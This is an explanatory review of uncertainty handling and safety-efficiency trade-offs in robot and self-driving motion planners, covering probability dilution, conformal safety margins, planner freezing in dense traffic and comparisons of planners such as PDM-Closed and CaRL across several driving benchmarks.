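In this invented example, a collision means coming within 1 metre of a pedestrian, and the position error has the same standard deviation in every direction.

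| Standard deviation of the position error | 0.5 m | 1 m | 2 m | 4 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision probability, pedestrian predicted in the robot's path | 86% | 39% | 12% | 3% |
| Collision probability, pedestrian predicted 3 m to the side | under 0.01% | 1.1% | 4.1% | 2.3% |

As uncertainty grows, risk rises and then falls for the pedestrian to the side, but only falls for the pedestrian in the path. With a risk limit of 5% and a standard deviation of 4 metres, the planner would accept a plan that heads straight for the pedestrian's predicted position.

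The problem is familiar from spaceflight. *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) shows that if the uncertainty in the distance between two satellites is ten times their combined size, the calculated probability that they will miss each other is always at least 99.5%, even if they are on a collision course. The paper argues that the arithmetic is correct but the interpretation is wrong. A collision would be unlikely if the satellites' paths really were that random, but poor tracking data don't make them random. Worse data can therefore lower the calculated probability of a collision without reducing the actual risk.

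A stricter risk limit is an unreliable remedy. Balch and colleagues examined a threshold of 0.044%, which a NASA group used to mark high-risk satellite encounters. The threshold would catch about 91% of impending head-on collisions if the uncertainty were ten times the satellites' combined size, 65% at 20 times, and none above about 34 times. They recommend keeping the satellites' uncertainty ellipses from overlapping, because the ellipses grow as the data get worse. *Point Mass in the Confidence Distribution* (2023) disputes part of their diagnosis, arguing that probability dilution is distinct from the broader statistical flaw they blame for it.

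Planners that convert a risk limit into extra clearance also avoid dilution, because the clearance grows with the uncertainty, but there may not be enough room for it.

### How far to trust the corridor results

The increase in speed appears to be real, even though Serfling and colleagues averaged travel times only over successful runs. In the sparsest corridor, where at least 98% of runs succeeded under both settings, also inflating the position uncertainty still cut the average travel time from 58.4 to 43.2 seconds. It did no visible harm there, and the share of time spent too close to pedestrians fell from 1.6% to 0.9%.

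The evidence on safety is weaker. A run counts as a success if the robot reaches the goal area, even if it came too close to people on the way. The figures for coming too close exclude failed runs, and Serfling and colleagues do not break down those failures by cause. The drop in success rate from 95.4% to 67.3% therefore shows that the robot often failed to reach the goal, but not how often it hit someone.

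The paper also defines its risk threshold of 0.95 in two ways. One equation limits the collision probability to 1 minus the threshold, or 5%, but the rule for rejecting plans compares the probability with the threshold itself. If the software follows that rule, it rejects a plan only when the estimated risk exceeds 95%, and it relies almost entirely on the risk term in the cost function to avoid risky plans. Dilution would weaken that term too, but the paper's explanation that the risk falls below the threshold would no longer fit.

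The results also do not show that good calibration gives the best driving. Two of the four miscalibrated settings beat the untuned default setting in the densest corridor, and all four beat it in the sparsest. Each of these four settings changed both the position and the prediction uncertainty. Raising the position uncertainty from too low to too high reduced success under both prediction settings, by 40 and 28 percentage points. Part of that drop may have another cause, because the parameters that Serfling and colleagues changed also affect how the localisation software estimates the robot's position.

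In every miscalibrated setting and at every density, the average predicted risk was lower than the share of time steps the robot spent too close to a pedestrian. A planner can therefore overestimate its position errors and still underestimate its collision risk. Some of the gap arises because the two measures cover different areas. As written, the risk formula covers a square around the robot with an area of 0.64 square metres, while the scoring counts any pedestrian within 0.8 metres, an area of 2 square metres.

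Some of the risk estimates were little or no better than predicting zero risk at every step. When prediction uncertainty was too low, the Brier scores in the densest corridor were 0.047 and 0.053, compared with about 0.048 and 0.053 for predicting zero. The best setting scored 0.035, where predicting zero would have scored about 0.041.

### Does better calibration improve driving?

The arithmetic of dilution applies to any planner that computes a collision probability from a spread of possible positions, but the corridor figures don't carry over to cars. A robot at walking pace can stop almost at once, and a car normally has lane markings and a map to help it find its position.

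Shah and colleagues ran a comparable test with a simulated car in nuPlan. They multiplied the variance of the predicted positions by factors from one quarter to five before passing it to a planner that keeps the car out of an ellipse around each vehicle. With the better of their two predictors, dividing the variance by three raised the overall score from 0.73 to 0.77, and multiplying it by five lowered the score to 0.64. Each score has a standard error of about 0.04, so only the drop clearly exceeds noise. Dividing the variance by four raised progress from 0.60 to 0.70 but cut time to collision from 3.2 to 2.3 seconds. Inflating the variance increased neither progress nor time to collision. With the other predictor, scaling had no consistent effect on progress, jerk or time to collision, although inflation again lowered the score.

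Scaling every forecast by the same factor can't correct a predictor that is overconfident in some scenes and underconfident in others. Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues instead retrained four pedestrian predictors to produce uncertainty ellipses of the right size, and compared the original and retrained versions in a simulated robot's planner on four sets of recordings. Calibration improved in 15 of the 16 comparisons. The robot's success rate rose in ten, fell in five and stayed the same in one. The largest gain was from 71% to 85%, in the most crowded recordings. Trips often took longer with better calibration. In one case the average trip lengthened from 4.6 to 6.3 seconds, because the robot waited for pedestrians or took longer detours.

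### Margins from past errors

Conformal prediction sets a safety margin directly from past errors, without assuming that they follow a bell curve or any other distribution. Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, describe the usual procedure. Engineers set aside some recorded encounters that they did not use for training. For each one, they measure the largest distance between the predicted and the true path, and then sort these errors from smallest to largest. For a target of 1 − α, the margin is the error at rank

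k = (N + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

where N is the number of encounters. With 99 encounters and a 90% target, k is 90. If the 90th smallest error is 1.4 metres, the planner keeps an extra 1.4 metres from the predicted path. A new encounter is equally likely to take any of the 100 possible ranks, so its error has at least a 90% chance of being within the margin. This holds even if the predictor is poor, although a poor predictor leads to a wide margin.

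The 90% is an average over all encounters. If junctions make up a tenth of the data, the margin might be large enough in 95% of cases on quiet streets but only 45% at busy junctions.

The new encounter must also come from the same mix of situations as the old ones. *When Environments Shift* (2026) lists changes in traffic density, visibility and social norms as reasons it may not. The planner can also cause the change itself. A new margin alters how the car drives, other people respond differently, and the old errors no longer describe their behaviour.

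Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues simulated this problem with a car and a pedestrian who moves away from it. They calibrated a margin for forecast error on pedestrians who ignored the car, and found that about 0.54 metres should cover 90% of paths. Once the pedestrian reacted to the car, the margin covered almost none. These figures measure forecast errors, not collisions. In another test, with drones trained to avoid each other, the reactions were milder and even the standard method stayed safe.

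The remedy is to start with a very wide margin and repeatedly collect new data under the current plan. Each new margin is the latest measured error plus an allowance for how much the next change of plan could alter other people's movements. In the car and pedestrian test, the margin shrank to about 0.78 metres and coverage stayed at the target. Setting this allowance requires knowing a limit on how strongly people react to the car, which is hard to establish for human drivers.

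In *Who Moved My Distribution?*, Binny (2025) also recalibrates repeatedly and reports success rates up to 9.6% higher than those of other conformal methods in simulations of two or three interacting agents. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that some of these corrections guarantee coverage only as a long-run average, or show that the process converges without guaranteeing coverage after each update.

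### Two conformal planners from 2026

Like value at risk (VaR), an ordinary conformal margin ignores how large the errors beyond it are. *Distribution-Free Risk-Aware Planning and Control Under Uncertainty Using Conformal Spectral Risk Control* (Eom and Ersal, 2026) extends the method to spectral risk measures, such as conditional value at risk (CVaR). These measures are weighted averages of all outcomes, in which worse outcomes never get less weight than better ones.

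The method adds one imaginary case with the largest possible error to the past errors, then finds the smallest margin for which the risk of (error − margin) is at most zero. Suppose the worst 10% of past errors range from 0.9 to 1.6 metres and average 1.2. A 90% conformal margin would be about 0.9 metres, while a margin based on CVaR at level 0.9, which is the average of the worst 10% of errors, would be slightly above 1.2 metres.

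Eom and Ersal simulated a vehicle with an obstacle moving towards it, and shifted every prediction by half a metre in both directions. The comparison planner also used CVaR at level 0.9, but calculated it from the faulty predictions.

| Planner | Avoided the obstacle | Broke the risk limit at least once | Average solving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVaR from the faulty predictions | 67.5% | 52.9% | 105 ms |
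| Conformal margin | 100% | 6.0% | 50 ms |

Over 1,000 runs, a cautious risk measure did not make up for a wrong forecast. The test favored the conformal method, however, because the calibration data and the test had the same error. Subtracting the average past error from each prediction might have helped the comparison planner just as much. Eom and Ersal report no figures for progress or comfort and leave changing conditions to future work.

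In *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection*, Chang and Ahmed (2026) calibrate the planner's choice instead of the forecast. They used the rule-based planner PDM-Closed on 300 nuPlan driving sessions from Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore. For each session, they estimated the smallest gap between the chosen 4-second plan and any other road user, then compared that estimate with the gap to the recorded traffic. They used half the sessions to set the correction and the other half to test it, with a 90% target.

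When Chang and Ahmed based the estimate on a single predicted future, the correction was 1.43 metres, and 68.7% of the test plans still had a guaranteed gap of zero or more. When they averaged over the worst sampled futures, the correction fell to 0.03 metres and the share rose to 87.3%. The guarantee held in 93% to 97% of sessions. With a single future, the correction ranged from 0.15 metres in Pittsburgh to 2.70 metres in Singapore, so a margin calibrated in one city may not suit another.

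The method could then override PDM-Closed during closed-loop driving in 50 scenarios with log replay. When the predicted gap for PDM-Closed's choice was negative, the car took the best-scoring alternative with a predicted gap of zero or more, if there was one. The car kept PDM-Closed's choice 93% of the time. Collision and comfort figures did not change, and the overall score fell from 0.944 to 0.940, mainly because the car made slightly less progress. The average smallest gap grew by less than 2 centimetres, which could be due to chance.

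This closed-loop version used the predicted gap without the conformal correction, and Chang and Ahmed claim no guarantee for it. A guarantee would require calibrating on complete drives with the interventions switched on.

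## What does caution cost in dense traffic?

Safety margins take up road space, which is scarce in dense traffic, so a planner that leaves a generous margin around every other car may find no acceptable path. Trautman and Krause (2010) call this the freezing robot problem in *Unfreezing the robot*. Once a robot's surroundings become complex enough, its planner treats every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours.

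### Why ordinary gaps look unsafe

Even if a planner has another car's exact position and speed, the driver might brake or accelerate gently, at up to 1 metre per second squared. The possible error in the car's predicted position then grows with the square of time, as with the reachable sets described earlier, from half a metre after one second to 8 metres after four.

Suppose the ego vehicle plans to merge into a 20-metre gap four seconds from now. The car at the front of the gap could be 8 metres further back than predicted, and the car at the rear 8 metres further forward. That would leave 4 metres, less than the length of most cars. Yet at 15 metres per second, a car covers 20 metres in 1.3 seconds, and human drivers merge into gaps like that every day.

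In *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, Trautman (2013) argues that even perfect forecasts would not be enough to get a robot through a dense crowd. When pedestrians walk shoulder to shoulder towards a robot, their predicted paths leave no way through, although they would step aside. In one cafeteria test, the robot hit a wall while trying to make way for people.

The planner in *Closed-Loop Refinement and Execution for Learned Driving Planners* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) normally checks a car's candidate plans against only the most probable path of each road user. It found no acceptable plan in 11.2% of the situations examined. When it had to keep clear of every path with a probability of at least 10%, that share rose to 22.6%. If no plan is acceptable, the car falls back on following the centre of its route at its current speed, with a radar check for obstacles ahead. The stricter test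 therefore makes the car rely more often on a much simpler planner.

### Remedies and their limits

One remedy is to rely on replanning. Because the planner will receive new measurements long before the four seconds are up, some earlier researchers kept the predicted uncertainty as small as the current measurement error. Trautman found that this works in sparse crowds but fails against the people walking shoulder to shoulder, who block the robot's way even when it knows their paths precisely. Replanning also helps less once a car is halfway into a lane and has few options left.

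Another remedy is to predict cooperation. Trautman's planner predicts the paths of the robot and the people around it jointly, so that each path makes room for the others. Tests compared it with other planners over 488 runs in a busy university dining hall. With nearly one person per square metre, the best version performed about as well as a human steering the robot remotely. A planner that ignored cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often.

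Kamran, Ren and Lauer (2021), in *High-level Decisions from a Safe Maneuver Catalog with Reinforcement Learning*, point out that some drivers open a gap for a merging car, some close it, and some are distracted and do not react at all. Their planner therefore never relies on cooperation for safety. It merges only if it can clear the shared stretch of road half a second before the car behind could get there, assuming that car accelerates at 4 m/s² up to 15 m/s.

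If the car behind is 30 metres away, the ego vehicle has 1.7 seconds to get clear when that car is travelling at 10 metres per second, and 2.3 seconds when it has slowed to 5. Until a merge is possible, a learned component chooses whether to keep up speed in case a gap opens, hold a steady speed, or slow down early. In simulation, this made merging faster and more comfortable without collisions. The ego vehicle still has to wait if no other driver slows down enough.

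The remaining option is to accept some risk, which raises the question of how much delay each reduction in risk costs.

### The trade-off as a curve

In this invented example, a car waits to cross a lane where other cars pass at random, at an average rate of q per second. It sets off only if the next car is at least τ seconds away. Its average wait is

(e^(qτ) − 1) / q − τ

Crossing takes 4 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1 second, so an accepted gap is sometimes too short and the next driver has to brake. The last two columns are for dense traffic.

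| Shortest gap accepted | Average wait, 360 cars an hour | Average wait, 1,080 cars an hour | Chance that the next driver must brake | Same, with half the uncertainty about crossing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 s | 0.9 s | 3.7 s | 10% | 5.5% |
| 5 s | 1.5 s | 6.6 s | 2.2% | 0.12% |
| 6 s | 2.2 s | 10.8 s | 0.23% | 0.0001% |
| 7 s | 3.1 s | 16.9 s | 0.01% | under 0.0001% |
| 8 s | 4.3 s | 25.4 s | 0.0002% | under 0.0001% |

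Requiring 8 seconds instead of 4 adds about 3 seconds to the wait in light traffic and about 22 in dense traffic. The benefit also shrinks with each additional second required. In dense traffic, going from 4 to 5 seconds adds 2.9 seconds of waiting and spares about eight drivers in a hundred from braking, while going from 7 to 8 adds 8.5 seconds and spares about one in ten thousand.

Raising the shortest gap the car accepts makes it less likely to force another driver to brake, but lengthens its wait. Plotting the chance of forced braking against the wait for different minimum gaps gives a trade-off curve. Halving the uncertainty about the crossing time shifts the whole curve. With a 5-second minimum gap, the car then waits less and forces fewer drivers to brake than it did with a 6-second minimum gap and the original uncertainty.

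A planner that has fewer collisions but makes less progress than another may simply be more cautious, not better at trading off safety against progress. A fair comparison therefore matches the planners on either collisions or progress.

### What published sweeps show

Running one planner at many settings traces such a curve. *Feasibility Restoration under Conflicting STL Specifications with Pareto-Optimal Refinement* (2026) describes a systematic method for when driving rules conflict. The method minimises one kind of risk while capping the others at a series of levels, then discards every plan that another plan matches or beats on all counts. The remaining plans form a Pareto front. *Learning the Pareto Space of Multi-Objective Autonomous Driving* (2026) instead maps the trade-offs between safety, efficiency and interaction from recordings of automated vehicles in real traffic. In such recordings,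 however, a quick and safe drive may just reflect an easy situation.

Studies of several planners described earlier also varied how cautious the planner was, but they usually covered only part of the curve. Ma and colleagues varied the ceiling on their risk field, and Li, Liu and Chen varied their risk limit, but neither study reported collision rates. Shah and colleagues came closer, finding that when their planner assumed less uncertainty, it made more progress but had a shorter time to collision, which looks like a move along the curve.

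Most papers compare different planners at one setting each. *ConsistencyPlanner* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tests its planner in Waymax, a simulator built on recorded traffic. The planner collided in 2.77% of scenarios and made 93.7% of the possible progress, while a rival, LatentDriver, collided in 3.17% and made 99.6%. ConsistencyPlanner was safer, but LatentDriver might have matched its collision rate if its developers had tuned it to give up about six percentage points of progress.

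A curve of collisions against progress measured at one traffic density may not hold at another. *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025) compares rewards for planners that learn by trial and error. When traffic density doubled, the collision rate under one partly risk-aware reward rose from 35.5% to 62.7%. With the full risk-aware reward, the rate in the denser traffic was 38.8%, still far too high for a real car. But in the lighter traffic, the planner with the full reward left the road in 7.3% of runs, compared with 0.2% under the partial one. A graph of collisions against progress would not show these road departures.

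Caution can improve the trade-off between safety and efficiency if the planner applies it only where there is danger. Qu and colleagues examined two decisions by their planner, SAFER. In a recorded crash, the predicted collision probability for the original driving began to rise 0.8 seconds before impact and reached 33%, and the planner chose to brake instead. At a busy junction with vehicles on both sides and pedestrians ahead, but no imminent collision, the planner kept the car in its lane and slowed down, and the predicted collision probability for that plan never exceeded 0.3%. These two examples illustrate targeted caution, but they can't show how often the planner gets it right.

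### Removing the reward for progress

Hu and colleagues tested what happens when a planner is no longer rewarded for moving forward. Their method improves the trajectory from an existing learned planner, using a cost function that rewards distance along the route and penalises closeness to other road users. A separate test then rejects any plan that comes within 5 centimetres of another road user's predicted position. An execution layer uses radar to limit speed and also smooths the braking.

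They removed one part at a time and drove 36 routes of the Bench2Drive benchmark in simulation.

| Version | Average share of route completed | Routes finished | Collisions | Collisions per km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 75.2% | 22 | 10 | 3.18 |
| No reward for progress | 57.6% | 15 | 2 | 0.79 |
| No clearance test | 74.4% | 20 | 17 | 5.40 |
| No execution layer | 75.6% | 22 | 16 | 4.98 |

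Without the reward for progress, average speed fell from 2.43 to 1.64 metres per second, and collisions per kilometre fell by three quarters. There were so few collisions that their decrease could be due to chance (p about 0.08). Hu and colleagues also warn that a stalled car may never reach the dangerous part of a route.

Dividing crashes by distance does not solve this problem. Suppose each of ten routes has 100 metres of quiet road followed by a junction where the planner crashes one time in five. A car that reaches every junction averages two crashes per kilometre. A car that stalls 10 metres short of nine of the junctions averages only 0.22, although it is no better at junctions. Counting crashes per junction reached would give both cars the same rate.

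Without the clearance test, the car drove almost exactly as far but had 17 collisions instead of 10. The test therefore seems to reduce collisions without reducing progress, although this difference could easily be due to chance (p about 0.25). The evidence is stronger for the method as a whole. On all 220 routes, it raised average completion from 55.7% to 71.5% and cut collisions per kilometre from 8.19 to 5.62, even though the car got further and so probably met more hazards. With another learned planner, DriveTransformer, collisions on 11 routes fell from 20 to 5, but completion also fell from 85.4% to 71.1%, so some or all of the drop in collisions may come from trading progress for safety.

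### Does caution always buy safety?

In *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested the open-source driving system Autoware on 14 driving skills in simulation. They ran each test case three times and graded collision-free runs on a five-step scale from "aggressive" to "ultra-conservative". Autoware passed a skill only if it avoided a collision in every run, and it passed six of the 14.

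The system was often extremely cautious in the tests it passed. When a stopped vehicle partly blocked its lane, 165 of its 168 stops (98%) were more than 5 metres away, in the most conservative distance zone. When it followed another car at a steady speed, it stayed at least 5.5 seconds behind, while the normal range is 0.9 to 2.2 seconds. But in another 84 runs with the stopped vehicle, it did not stop at all, and it once passed within about a quarter of a metre.

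In the roundabout test, another vehicle entered while Autoware was already going round, and 102 of 222 runs ended in a collision. Autoware had started braking within 1.5 seconds in 82 of those. But in 96 of the 102 collisions it braked at an average of no more than 0.5 metres per second squared, when the median run needed 4.8. In the other six, it passed the merging point first and then slowed almost to a standstill, and the entering vehicle hit it from behind.

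A test with vehicles cutting in suggests part of the explanation. Autoware's average braking was between 1.65 and 2.07 metres per second squared in all 108 runs, although the braking needed ranged from 0.11 to 4.88. It braked far too hard in the easiest cases and not hard enough in the most difficult one. Keeping a long distance from a parked car does nothing to correct this. It also didn't help pedestrians who crossed away from a marked crossing. Autoware hit them in 78 of 99 runs, but hit nobody in 150 runs at a marked crossing.

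Unnecessary caution can also create danger. In a longer test drive, Autoware stopped during a left turn on a green light and blocked the traffic behind it, because its forecast did not account for the red light facing another car. *Risk-Constrained Interactive Planning for Balancing Safety and Efficiency of Autonomous Vehicles* (Bernhard, 2022) gives the example of a car that, while turning left, brakes abruptly to keep a safe distance from the car ahead and is hit by an oncoming driver who expected it to clear the junction. Benchmarks that count only at-fault collisions can miss some of these problems.

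Liu and colleagues ran Autoware for about 3,500 simulated laps and estimated that it crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly 1,000 times the human rate. They gave Autoware the exact positions of other road users, so faulty sensors can't explain the result. They note that Autoware may not perform as well as commercial systems.

### Who bears the risk?

A car can lower its own risk by raising someone else's. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* measures this by estimating the risk of each possible collision twice, once from the car's point of view and once from the other road user's. The estimates can differ because a cyclist would suffer more in a crash than a driver, or because one of the two can't see the other. An "egoistic" planner counts only the car's risk, an "altruistic" one counts only other people's, and a "collective" one averages the two.

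In 683 simulated scenarios, the collective planner reduced the risk to each other road user by 8.4% to 22.3% compared with the egoistic planner, while the car's own risk rose by 7.5% to 8.7%. The range reflects how predictable the researchers assumed the car was to others. Average distance travelled changed little, from 1.2% less at T-junctions to 1.7% more in merges. In one example, the car merged into a narrow gap when the researchers assumed that others could predict it well, but slowed down and merged later when they assumed otherwise.

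The altruistic planner did worst overall. At T-junctions it covered up to 11% less distance than the egoistic planner, and the average distance to the nearest road user fell from 4.1 to 3.6 metres. It put the car at much more risk than the collective planner did, without consistently making others much safer.

These percentages are estimates of risk, not collisions. The simulated road users also did not react to the car, so the study can't show what happens when another driver has to brake for it or gets impatient behind it.

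The risks to other road users can also conflict. In *Feasibility Restoration under Conflicting STL Specifications with Pareto-Optimal Refinement*, moving along the Pareto front reduces the risk to another vehicle but increases the risk to a pedestrian, a trade-off that a single "safety" axis would hide.

### How much risk to allow

Bernhard proposes taking guidance from human drivers, who often break formal safety distances in dense traffic to keep it flowing. The designers define a safety envelope around the car, such as a safe following distance, and set a risk budget, the largest share of time for which a plan may violate it. Bernhard notes that calculating a meaningful collision probability takes too much computation to do while driving. But envelope violations are much more common than collisions, so a planner can estimate their frequency from far fewer simulated futures.

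Suppose a car 4.5 metres long merges into the middle of a 30-metre gap, with all traffic travelling at 15 metres per second. The car ahead is then 12.75 metres away, but the Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) rule, with the settings used earlier, requires 25.7 metres, so a planner that strictly follows the rule would not merge. If the car merges and then slows by 2 metres per second over two seconds, it satisfies the rule again after about 3.2 seconds, because a slower car needs less distance. If we ignore the car behind, a planner allowed to break the rule 10% of the time could make one such merge every 32 seconds.

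The right budget depends on how strict the envelope is. Liu and colleagues cite an average following time of 1.42 seconds for human drivers on motorways, or about 43 metres at 30 metres per second. With the same settings, RSS requires 79 metres at that speed, so a typical driver probably violates it most of the time. A budget copied from those drivers would hardly restrict the planner. The same drivers would yield a much smaller budget under a looser envelope.

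A share of time also does not measure how serious a violation is. Three seconds spent 1 metre too close use as much of the budget as three seconds spent 15 metres too close. Human drivers may also be able to follow closely without crashing because they watch the traffic several cars ahead, and a planner with poorer forecasts could not anticipate that traffic as well.

Bernhard justifies the trade-off for speeds below 50 kilometres per hour, where crashes are less severe. That argument is strongest for people inside cars, because being hit at 50 kilometres per hour could kill a pedestrian even if two drivers who collided at that speed would be unhurt. A budget based on how closely cars follow one another should therefore not apply to the space a car leaves for pedestrians.

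## Which planners do best on shared benchmarks?

A shared benchmark tests every planner on the same scenes with the same scoring rules, so the results depend less on each developer's choice of tests and competitors. PDM-Closed, a rule-based planner, has been the leading baseline on nuPlan since 2023. PDM-Hybrid, which adds a learned component to it, won the benchmark's competition that year.

### How PDM-Closed works

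PDM-Closed first finds the centreline of the lanes that lead to its destination. It then generates a candidate trajectory along this line for each combination of target speed and sideways offset, so five speeds and three offsets would give 15 candidates. The Intelligent Driver Model sets each candidate's acceleration, so the car slows down for a vehicle ahead.

Next, the planner simulates how the car would follow each candidate and scores the results on at-fault collisions, staying on the road, driving direction, progress, time to collision, speed limit and comfort (Fan, Cui and colleagues, 2025, *SAH-Drive*). PDM-Closed follows the highest-scoring candidate, or brakes hard if even that one would soon lead to a collision. It has no learned parts, assigns no probabilities to what other drivers might do and uses no risk measure.

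*RAPiD* (Reddy, Barua and colleagues, 2026) reports that PDM-Closed scores 92.8 out of 100 with log replay and 92.1 with reactive traffic on Val14, a standard set of 1,118 nuPlan scenarios. The Intelligent Driver Model alone scores 75.6 and 77.3, so simulating and scoring alternatives adds about 17 and 15 points, respectively.

PDM-Closed does well partly because it chooses trajectories by nearly the same criteria that nuPlan uses to grade them. The scenes also suit it because, as Reddy and colleagues note, a planner can score highly on nuPlan by following its lane cautiously, with little interaction. In *nuPlan-R*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025) suspect that rule-based planners also benefit from nuPlan's simple reactive vehicles, which follow the Intelligent Driver Model too. That can't explain much of PDM-Closed's score on Val14, because the planner scores just as well with log replay.

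Planners of several other kinds have since reached similar scores. CaRL, which learns by trial and error, scores 93.1 on Val14 with reactive traffic, about the same as the refined versions of CoPlanner and Diffusion Planner described earlier. If scores have a standard deviation of 20 points across scenes, an average over 1,118 scenes has a standard error of 0.6, so a one-point spread is too small to rank the planners.

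### Unfamiliar cities

The differences are larger in the benchmark *Shift & Drift*. Canevaro and colleagues ran five planners on the 1,182 crowded scenes from Germany and San Francisco described earlier, using the loosened scoring thresholds. The learned planners had not trained on any of these places. PLUTO is a hybrid, here meaning a learned planner with a rule-based layer that corrects its output. In the table, the first figure is for log replay and the second is for reactive traffic.

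| Planner | Kind | nuPlan score | Shift & Drift score | At-fault collisions | Progress | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | Rule-based | 92.8 → 92.1 | 48.1 → 50.0 | 10.8% → 9.9% | 50% → 53% | 72% → 72% |
| PlanTF | Learned, imitation | 84.3 → 77.0 | 34.0 → 49.4 | 14.0% → 16.2% | 36% → 59% | 79% → 83% |
| Diffusion Planner | Learned, imitation | 89.9 → 82.8 | 37.5 → 49.4 | 21.1% → 28.0% | 49% → 74% | 62% → 69% |
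| CaRL | Learned, trial and error | **93.9 → 93.1** | **72.6 → 70.3** | 10.8% → 15.6% | **83% → 84%** | 78% → 75% |
| PLUTO | Hybrid | 92.9 → 92.1 | 36.7 → 63.0 | 11.0% → 10.7% | 39% → 61% | 70% → 83% |
| Recorded human | – | 96.4 → 82.0 | 90.7 → 71.6 | 0% → 21.8% | 99% → 99% | 91% → 91% |

PDM-Closed lost almost half its nuPlan score, mainly because it made too little progress. With log replay, it covered less than 20% of the human driver's distance in a third of the scenes and scored zero in each of them. In one scene, most of the planners stayed behind parked vehicles that CaRL passed by using the opposite lane.

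CaRL's lead also comes from progress. With log replay, it collided exactly as often as PDM-Closed. With reactive traffic, it collided in about 184 scenes, compared with 117 for PDM-Closed, a difference too large to be due to chance. But CaRL drove much further. Dividing collisions by progress gives both planners about 19 collisions per 100 scenes' worth of human driving with reactive traffic. With log replay, it gives 13 for CaRL and 21 for PDM-Closed. This adjustment is rough because the scenes differ in length, but it suggests that standing still accounts for much of PDM-Closed's low collision rate.

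Canevaro and colleagues suggest three reasons for CaRL's results. Its training reward matches nuPlan's scoring criteria, it learned to recover from its own mistakes, and it trained with both replayed and reactive traffic. They did not test these explanations separately. CaRL was also the only planner in the comparison that learned by trial and error, so the results may not hold for other such planners.

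Another part of the benchmark disturbs the car's acceleration and steering, as a crosswind or misaligned wheels might. The strongest lasting disturbance typically changes acceleration by about 0.75 metres per second squared for around half a second. On nuPlan's own scenes with log replay, it lowered CaRL's score to 87.1, PDM-Closed's to 70.5, PLUTO's to 63.4 and Diffusion Planner's to 52.9. In one run, Diffusion Planner drifted out of its lane and into oncoming traffic.

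### Scooters and pedestrians at the side

In *HetroD*, Chen, Chang and colleagues (2026) used drones to film six busy roads in Taiwan. Scooters outnumber cars there, and about 70% of the recorded road users are pedestrians, cyclists, or scooter and motorcycle riders. Chen and colleagues tested PDM-Closed and the Intelligent Driver Model on 4,420 scenarios from these recordings with log replay, and compared the results with those on nuPlan scenes.

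PDM-Closed's at-fault collision rate rose from 0.6% on the nuPlan scenes to 4.0% in Taiwan. Its progress fell from 0.91 to 0.78 and its comfort score from 0.31 to 0.21. Sideways contacts with two-wheelers or pedestrians accounted for 2.2 of the 4.0 percentage points, and frontal contacts with them for only 0.4. A check for obstacles ahead often misses a scooter that squeezes past. But replayed scooters can't swerve out of the way, so some of these collisions might not happen in real traffic.

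PDM-Closed's overall score fell from 0.83 to 0.70 in this traffic. The lower score is still inflated, because Chen and colleagues switched off the penalty for leaving the road. Both planners follow the map's centreline rigidly and would often have incurred this penalty on very narrow roads. The comparison includes no learned planners, so it doesn't show whether another kind of planner would do better.

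The results on the nuPlan scenes were also unusual, because the Intelligent Driver Model scored 0.85, slightly above PDM-Closed. On Val14 with log replay, PDM-Closed leads it by 17 points. Chen and colleagues used different simulation software, V-Max, as well as the altered score. Changes like these can reverse the order of two planners even when the recordings come from the same source.

### Obstacles and lane changes

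Experts created the interPlan benchmark by manually altering recorded nuPlan scenes (Yao, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025, *AGENTS-LLM*). In some scenes, the car has to get around a construction zone, an accident or a parked vehicle, respond to a pedestrian who steps out at a bus stop, or overtake through the oncoming lane. In other scenes, it must change lanes among vehicles at most 100, 50 or 33 metres apart. A run scores zero if the car collides, leaves the road, stands still for too long or gets stuck behind an obstacle.

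PDM-Closed has the highest interPlan score in the comparison by Reddy and colleagues, though it scores only 42. Their own planner, RAPiD, scores 30, and Diffusion Planner scores 29. PDM-Closed leads the best learned planner by 12 points, compared with about 9 on Val14 with reactive traffic. The interPlan comparison does not include CaRL, which beats PDM-Closed on Val14.

PDM-Closed handles some types of scene much better than others. It scores 74 for edging past parked vehicles, but 18 in construction zones, 9 for overtaking and 0 at accident sites. Fan and colleagues point out that it can't change lanes, yet it scores 62 in the lane-change scenes at every traffic density, probably because it stays in its lane and gets partial credit for driving safely. RAPiD scores only 42, 27 and 49 in the same scenes in light, medium and dense traffic. Each type has only ten scenes, so a single crash can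 change a planner's score for that type by up to 10 points.

Fan and colleagues built the hybrid planner SAH-Drive to address these gaps. It uses PDM-Closed in ordinary driving and switches to a diffusion model when PDM-Closed's candidates score poorly or the car seems trapped behind another vehicle. To avoid overly aggressive manoeuvres, it blends the diffusion model's best trajectory with PDM-Closed's, giving more weight to whichever scores higher. They reported that SAH-Drive achieved the best interPlan results at the time.

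### The same planners in different traffic

The behavior of other vehicles can change which planner scores best. Peng and colleagues replaced nuPlan's rule-based vehicles with a diffusion model that imitates recorded traffic. The model controls the vehicles most likely to interact with the ego vehicle, while the rest repeat their recorded movements. The table gives overall scores on a random set of scenes and on a set chosen for difficulty.

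| Planner | Random scenes, rule-based traffic | Random scenes, learned traffic | Hard scenes, rule-based traffic | Hard scenes, learned traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDM-Closed | **91.6** | **90.6** | 75.2 | 67.3 |
| PDM-Hybrid | 91.3 | 90.5 | **76.1** | 67.4 |
| PlanTF | 78.9 | 85.0 | 60.3 | 73.4 |
| Diffusion Planner | 83.2 | 88.5 | 68.8 | **75.7** |
| Recorded human | 75.9 | 94.3 | 68.8 | 85.9 |

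On the random scenes, learned traffic reduced PDM-Closed's lead over Diffusion Planner from about 8 points to 2. On the hard scenes, PDM-Closed went from about 6 points ahead to 8 behind. It scored above zero in 81% of the hard scenes, about as often as PlanTF, but it reached at least half marks on every main criterion in only 47%, compared with 67% for PlanTF. Peng and colleagues don't break the scores down further, so it is unclear which criteria PDM-Closed did poorly on.

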